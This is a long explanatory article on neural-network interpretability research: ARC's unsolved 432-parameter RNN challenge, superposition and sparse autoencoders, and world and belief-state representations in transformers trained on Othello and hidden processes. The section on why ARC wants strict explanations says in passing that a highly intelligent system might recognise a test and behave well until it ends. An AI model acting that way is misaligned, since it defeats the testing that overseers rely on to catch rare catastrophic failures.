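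The other three neurons compare the newest number with a maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the number one place before the newest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before it. On a list that begins 2, 5, 3, 1, these formulas give:

| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
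| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 5. The largest of the remaining numbers is 3, which exceeds the newest number by 2. Leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out.

The researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and gets 99% of lists right. This design needs 22 hidden neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so it can't be a copy. The researchers also found no counterpart in the trained network for most of the hand-built neurons.

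That leaves 11 neurons, most of them more densely connected than the five above. The formulas for those five are only approximations, and the researchers didn't work out how the errors build up. They therefore have no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. For most of the larger networks in the collection, they would consider an estimate as good as sampling's a major breakthrough. They have set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge.

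### Attempts by readers

Two readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One approximated what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation overall, but closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. It fits well with the leave-one-out account, in which a neuron switches from the largest number to the second-largest exactly when the number it leaves out is the largest. The reader had not yet examined the other neurons, or how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

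Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that replacing all but the two largest inputs with zeros raised its accuracy to 100%, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. Almost every ablation seriously harmed the network's performance, which means the network uses the neurons that are still unexplained.

According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as strong, separates the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest. If Keane is right, this network represents a whole number as an angle, as the networks for modular addition do, although its task is not circular.

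A respondent asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, and pointed out that Keane had only observed the correlations so far and would have to deduce them from the weights. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Given that pattern, the rest of the calculation is linear, so the steps can be multiplied together into a single matrix. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes before the second-largest, and one direction accounts for 87–93% in the opposite order. This simplifies the calculation considerably, but there is a different matrix for every pair of positions, and Keane doesn't give an estimate of accuracy in the comments.

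### Work since the challenge

The Alignment Research Center's later publications treat the problem as unsolved. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes good estimation for trained networks as hard "even for tiny models". The challenge uses networks with random weights instead, and contestants estimate the average outputs of MLPs with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. The Center plans to solve this case first and then adapt the methods to each step of training.

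The Center has methods that beat sampling on very wide random MLPs, but they break down as the number of layers grows. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that methods for trained MLPs will probably need access to the training process as well as the finished weights. The Center also expects random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs, because complicated structure arises more easily when the same weights are reused at every step. The 432-parameter network is both trained and recurrent, so it may be harder than its small size suggests.

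Other small RNNs have complete explanations. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) studied networks with as few as two hidden neurons that add two binary numbers digit by digit. Anselmi trained them with a custom loss, tidied some of the resulting weights by hand, and proved that the tidied networks correctly add numbers of any length.

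Binary addition is a much easier case because the network only has to store whether it is carrying a 1. Its hidden state stays within a few separate regions, and each step maps these regions into their own interiors, so small errors disappear instead of accumulating. The second-largest number, by contrast, can be arbitrarily close to the largest, and then a small error changes the answer.

### Whether the standard is too strict

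Most uses of an explanation don't require a precise estimate of the network's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could track grokking without deriving their network's accuracy from its weights. Similarly, neurons 2 and 4 already show how the 432-parameter network keeps track of the largest number. By this reasoning, the Center's result shows that complete explanations are hard to find, but it doesn't justify dismissing partial ones.

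An explanation can also meet the standard even if nobody can understand it. The Center expects that explanations of large networks may be as big as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. The researchers accept that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

They set the strict standard mainly because they want to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose an AI system does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ tests. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. This method works only if the conditions really are independent,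 which depends on how the system works internally. Testing could also mislead because a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

The 11 unexplained neurons matter for this purpose because a rare failure could depend on them. A partial explanation that covers typical behaviour does little to rule out such failures.

A formal guarantee, such as the compact proofs for permutation networks, would offer even more assurance. The Center considers proof unworkable for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all the parts. For example, to prove that a curve detector works, one would have to show that no other neuron cancels its input. With a mechanistic estimate, one assumes there is no such neuron until someone points one out. On a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, the Center's estimates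 came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved minimums did.

The researchers also argue that language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first. The argument applies only to complete understanding, which even the Center doesn't expect to reach easily. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director describes its programme in 2026 as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

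## Storing more features than neurons: the toy model of superposition

Each of the five neurons that researchers understood in the 432-parameter network computes one quantity. In larger networks, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

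The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that partly overlap. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. However, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once.

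Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features stored at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident in a network with enough neurons for every feature, if the random starting weights push two features towards the same neuron and training never separates them. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model.

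### The model

To study superposition directly, Elhage and colleagues invented data with known features. An input $x$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The entry of $W^TW$ in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much features $i$ and $j$ overlap. The loss is $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the squared error on feature $i$.

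This set-up assumes much of the superposition hypothesis. The features are independent and sparse (rarely active), they outnumber the dimensions, and the network is trained only to reproduce them. The experiments therefore can't show that language or images consist of such features, but they can show whether gradient descent drops the features that don't fit or makes features share dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

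The smallest case has two equally important features and a single number to store them in. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1 when active.

One solution is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the second, which is $p/2$. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

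The alternative is to store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1 and zero bias. The stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. If $x_2$ is 0.5 instead, then $h = 0.3$ and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two inputs.

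Errors therefore occur only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, and there are two such errors, so the expected cost is $p^2/3$. Sharing wins when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{4}{7}.$$

The advantage grows quickly as features get sparser. Sharing adds about a ninth as much loss as dropping a feature when $p = 0.1$, and about a hundredth as much when $p = 0.01$.

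The ReLU makes this possible. Shi and colleagues point out that when features are either on or off, the best linear readout of $h$ recovers only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. Losing half the variance of each of two features is as bad as losing all the variance of one, so a linear network gains nothing by having two features share $h$.

The threshold of 4/7 is specific to this example. If the second feature has a lower importance $I$, the threshold becomes $4I/(2+5I)$, or 0.16 when $I$ is 0.1. If the features are equally important and either on or off, it is 1/3. The calculation compares only two candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved a version without biases exactly and found a third solution. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 0.71, so the network stores something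 close to the sum of the features.

### From separate directions to regular shapes

Trained networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features of decreasing importance and about five dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, and gradually the more important ones did too. In networks without the ReLU, features never shared dimensions, however sparse they were.

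In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features arranged themselves in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues found these by calculating how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The vector $w_i$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and the sum includes that feature's overlap with itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has $D_i = 1$. For three features 120° apart in a plane, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$. The measured values clustered at a few such fractions.

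| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different shapes lie at right angles to each other, so features interfere only within their own shape. In the triangle, the network can recover a single active feature perfectly, because its overlaps with the other two are negative and ReLU removes them. But if all three are equally active, they cancel, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no active features.

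Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of these results. The Redwood group found that the boundary between dropping and sharing looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to the toy model.

### Correlated features

Real features are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues tested networks on some artificially correlated features. When there was room, the networks tended to store these features at right angles. With less room, they stored them side by side, and with even less, they merged them.

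In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Interference often helped the network here. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the network's estimate for "Christmas". If all twelve months appeared, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed many of the remaining false alarms. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the rest of the passage than without it.

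The directions therefore formed clusters of words on similar topics and a circle of months in calendar order, as in real language models, rather than spreading out into regular shapes. The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay. Storing every word separately takes a total squared weight of about one per word, while storing only the main patterns of correlation takes about one per dimension, so weight decay favours the patterns.

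The circle of months has a different origin from the circles in modular addition, where no two numbers appear together more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues argue that the addition network needs sines and cosines for its calculation, and that plotting these two values produces a circle without any superposition. Their own addition network was still 94% accurate when they kept only these values, but only 3% accurate when they removed them. So a circle in a plot isn't enough to tell why the network arranged its representation that way.

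So the regular shapes seem to depend on the features being independent, but the sharing of dimensions does not. With 800 dimensions, the network stored the 522 most frequent words, which a linear readout could recover to the required accuracy, and another 4,073 words that needed a nonlinear readout.

### Computing with shared neurons

Networks also have to calculate with their features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, which would take 200 neurons. When the features were sparse, the network learned to use the same neurons for several features and computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

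Computing with features in superposition takes many more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about sparse on-or-off features. The number of features that a layer of $m$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $m$. But if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs between pairs of features, the length of the list can grow only about as fast as $m^2/\log m$. This limit applies to general-purpose designs, and a network specialised for one list may do better.

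It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network appeared to compute in superposition, because it beat one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the training target also mixed the features, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing.

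Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then used a clean version of the task. With squared error, the loss used in the original toy model, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network shared neurons between features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Shared computation therefore depends on the task and the loss, not only on the features being sparse.

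### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores sparse features as overlapping directions, researchers might be able to recover the directions from its activations. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as one way of dealing with superposition, and the sparse autoencoder became a standard tool for it. It works like the toy model in reverse. It takes the activations $h$ from one layer of a trained network, expands them into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

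$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that makes $z$ sparse, for example by keeping only the 64 largest entries. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it.

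Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Many of the autoencoders' latents have clear meanings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe one in Pythia 160M that responds to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes", and another that responds to percent signs.

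But Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents depend on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations, so any disagreement came from the autoencoders and not from the language model. They counted a latent as shared if its match in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents also had clear meanings, so each autoencoder lacked interpretable features that another had learned.

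Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between autoencoders. They trained 96 on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a latent from one reappeared in about 75% of the others. Their autoencoders were smaller and their matching rule was looser, which may explain some of the difference. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other autoencoders or almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

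The unstable latents also filled much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, but the autoencoders divided that region along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with known features, where the autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features in it.

Changing the size of an autoencoder also changes its latents. A general latent in a small autoencoder can split into several specific latents in a larger one. A specific latent can take over cases from a general one, so that a latent for words beginning with L does not activate on "lion" because another latent covers that word. The toy model has a definite number of features, but the number an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many latents the researcher gave it.

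Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Researchers call the part they miss "dark matter", and the errors accumulate when reconstructions replace the activations in several layers. Even a good reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder found the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stay at or near their random starting values. One of these versions scored 0.88 on a measure of how interpretable its latents are, and its fully trained counterpart scored 0.90.

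Latents can still help detect a concept or steer a model's behaviour. But a list of latents is one workable description of a layer, and there is little reason to treat it as the complete list of features Elhage and colleagues hoped for.

### Scaling laws and adversarial attacks

Larger language models have lower loss, and the loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use a version of the toy model to explain this. When their network stored only the most frequent features, its loss came from the features it dropped, so the shape of the curve depended on how common the dropped features were. When it stored all the features in superposition, the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so doubling the width should halve this loss. The toy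 networks behaved this way for a wide range of feature frequencies.

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its weights in the output layer as the feature's direction. These models represent tens of thousands of tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

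This agreement is suggestive, but it could have other explanations. The average squared overlap between tokens was also close to $1/m$, but random directions would give the same result. Wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the extra layers reduce the loss at a similar rate. They measured overlaps only in the output layer. A stronger test would change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

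The toy model also predicts that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a mistake. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same link in small classifiers, where all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once a classifier had as many dimensions as classes and its directions no longer overlapped. For deep image classifiers, the evidence so far is correlational. Studies also disagree on whether training a network to resist attacks reduces the number of features it represents.

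### The forecast from 2022

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the regular shapes and how these form during training.

This forecast has held up well. The case for superposition is strongest in the output layers of language models, where the number of tokens is known. In the middle layers it is plausible but harder to test, because researchers must estimate the features with tools that assume superposition. The regular shapes have not carried over to networks trained on correlated text. The idea that each feature has one direction is only partly right, since Shi and colleagues cite language-model concepts that take up several dimensions or lie along curves.

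Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons for each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

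## Board games and hidden states: what sequence predictors keep track of

The toy model of superposition is easy to study because researchers chose its features. They can study sequence prediction the same way, by picking a process that produces symbols, such as a board game, and training a network only to predict the next symbol. They then look in the network's activations for the state of the process, such as the position on the board. The network might not represent this state, since it could also predict well using a long list of correlations between symbols.

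### A transformer trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A move can therefore flip discs placed many turns earlier.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played, written as 60 unrelated symbols, and contained nothing about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained on games with only three of the four possible opening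 moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. If the probe classified the disc on E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the edit in each subsequent layer, because those layers also read unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that were legal on the altered board.

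The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missed and illegal moves. Without the edit, its choices would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board. On altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because the training games contain no such boards.

### Mine and theirs

The poor result for linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then got 0.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 25% using the black and white labels.

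The rules are the same for both players, so the network only needs to distinguish "mine" from "theirs". The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. A direction for black would have to reverse after every move, but a linear probe's direction is fixed.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations flipped a disc, and the network then made 0.10 errors per case. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction led to 0.02 errors per case. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same kind of linear representation. Its probe succeeded even on a network with a single layer, which means that much of the board is available after very little computation.

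Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores part of the board may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

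### Many local rules

These edits show that the network uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. Its eight layers are too few to replay up to 60 moves one at a time. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in the late layers, whose output isn't available to the early layers at the next move.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report, suggests that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 become more likely to be "theirs". The rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

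The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, some neurons each respond to patterns for a single move. These neurons detected 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corner moves can't be legal in the first few turns.

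This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Removing one of the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average. The researchers also say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

A reader of the post objected that a compact algorithm can look like this too. An ordinary program for finding legal moves carries out a long series of local checks. If a computer did all the checks at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates the whole list of rules. If the network applied one rule in the same way at every square, it would have an algorithm, but if every square had its own exceptions, "bag of heuristics" would be a fair name. (Heuristics also appear in accounts of how language models do arithmetic.)

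In either case, local rules are compatible with the editing results. The rules describe how the network works out the board, and the edits show that it then uses the board to choose moves.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. In many other processes, the observed symbols leave the state uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, a term from the theory of optimal prediction that doesn't imply that the network has beliefs in the everyday sense.

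Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. Before each letter, it switches state with probability 0.1. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and the other letter with probability 0.2. An ideal observer who sees the letter A twice would calculate as follows.

1. Before any symbols, the probability of state A is 0.5.
2. The first A raises it to $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.80$.
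3. The state may now switch, which lowers the probability to $0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.
4. The second A raises it to $0.74 \times 0.8 / (0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2) \approx 0.92$.

The order of the symbols matters, so counting them is not enough. After AAB the probability of state A is 0.56, but after BAA it is 0.84, because older symbols are weaker evidence of the current state.

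In general, if $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one for each state, the belief after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad\text{here with}\quad T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.72 & 0.02\\ 0.08 & 0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting $x$. For example, 0.72 is $0.9 \times 0.8$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

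### The predicted fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and further symbols produce copies within copies, so the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers could calculate its exact shape before examining a network, which made the prediction unusually specific.

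They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone could not have produced the fractal.

In Mess3, the belief and the probabilities of the next symbol determine each other, so a network that represented only those probabilities would give the same picture. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. The process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and starts again. An observer waiting for the first random bit and one waiting for the second both predict 50:50, but they expect different sequences afterwards.

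Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The network therefore represented more than it needed to predict the next symbol. Finding this result required combining the activations of all layers, since the final layer no longer contained the full geometry.

The finding for Mess3 holds across random seeds. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the fractal grew sharper as predictions improved. In one run that was ten times longer still, the error in the beliefs eventually rose slightly and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs and may learn a close approximation instead.

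### Whether the network uses the beliefs

All this evidence came from probes. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen intervened on the original Mess3 network. They moved its activations along a probe's directions to change the belief, then compared the network's prediction with the one the new belief implied.

An ordinary probe, fitted only for accuracy, recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions barely changed the output. It used directions in which the activations hardly vary. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, had about 40 times the error in reading beliefs, but intervening with it changed the output mostly as predicted, with a squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.21 for the first probe.

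The network uses something close to the belief geometry, but the clearest picture of the fractal comes from directions it doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, and in Mess3 this can't distinguish a belief about the hidden state from a prediction of the next symbol. Running the same test in the earlier layers of the network trained on random bits would be more informative.

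### How attention approximates belief updating

An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention adds up a separate correction for each symbol, and that the corrections are exponentially smaller for older symbols.

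This can't be exactly right. In the two-state example, the latest A alone would raise the probability of state A from 0.5 to 0.80, and the earlier A alone would raise it to 0.74. Adding both corrections gives $0.5 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 1.04$, which is impossible for a probability. The correct value is 0.92. After attention, the activations in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks formed a different fractal from the true one, with the shape their equations predicted. The MLP then converted it into approximately the right beliefs.

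### Several hidden states, and text

A realistic process has many things to track at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes, so that each of 432 tokens stood for one combination of their outputs. Tracking the joint state would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks still used about 10 dimensions at first and more only later in training. Recurrent networks also represented all five processes, but many of the wider ones spread their activations over more dimensions.

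Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the test closer to language. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions taken from a sparse autoencoder. A hidden state, one of eight arranged in a ring, determined which direction was used. At each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to a neighbour.

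Jerpelea trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text, and a linear probe recovered 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs. A control network, trained on text in which the state could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 41% on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight directions in the text, and only a small part from learning how the state moves. The average activations for the eight states gave clearer evidence of the ring. The true order fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, though the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation.

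### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, first posted in March 2026 by researchers in Leipzig, compares architectures on a task set on a square grid. A walker takes 20 steps up, down, left or right and must finish at a given point. All routes that do so are equally likely. The network sees the moves so far and predicts the next one.

The probabilities of the walker's future moves depend only on its position and the number of steps it has taken. For example, if a walker that must return to its starting point is four squares to the right of it after six steps, it next goes left with probability 41%, right with probability 13%, and up or down with probability 23% each.

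Small transformers learned to predict as well as possible, using a two-stage computation. The first attention layer attended almost evenly to the earlier moves. Up and down contributed opposite vectors, as did left and right, so averaging these vectors gave the walker's position divided by the number of moves. These coordinates and a measure of time accounted for 86–99% of the variation in the activations at this stage. The representation was nearly the same for walkers with one finishing point and with two. The MLP then converted it into different predictions for the two tasks.

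In one version, obstacles meant the walker could move only up or down at three different positions. The next-move probabilities were the same at all three, but the probabilities of later moves differed. The transformers still represented the three positions differently after attention.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Probes could recover the position and time from these too, but the coordinates accounted for only part of the hidden activations, and the networks had no separate stage for the map. The two architectures therefore represented the same information differently, as weak universality allows.

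A map is unusually easy to compute in this task, because a position on a grid is just the sum of the moves and attention is well suited to averaging. Summing the moves doesn't work in Othello, where a move's effect depends on the discs already on the board. The researchers also didn't test how either kind of network performs on walks unlike those in training.

### Good predictions without the expected state

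In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. They argue that a network has learned a world model only if it relies on those states when it learns something new.

In the simplest version of the test, every state gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the network is trained further on a few labelled examples. The network should then give the same answer for two lists of Othello moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers for lists that lead to different boards. Averaging over many random labellings shows which inputs the network treats as equivalent.

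Networks trained on Othello and on lattice problems, where moves change a position, did poorly. They tended to group inputs by which moves were legal next, so they merged distinct states that allowed the same next moves.

This is consistent with the editing results. Li and colleagues changed the board representation inside a trained network and observed its next move, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a new task. Further training may build on whatever is easiest to use, and the legal moves are an obvious candidate because the network already computes them for its output. A network can therefore use a board representation for one task without relying on it for others.

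Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen, but it did badly when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet. The formulas that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and differed between samples of solar systems.

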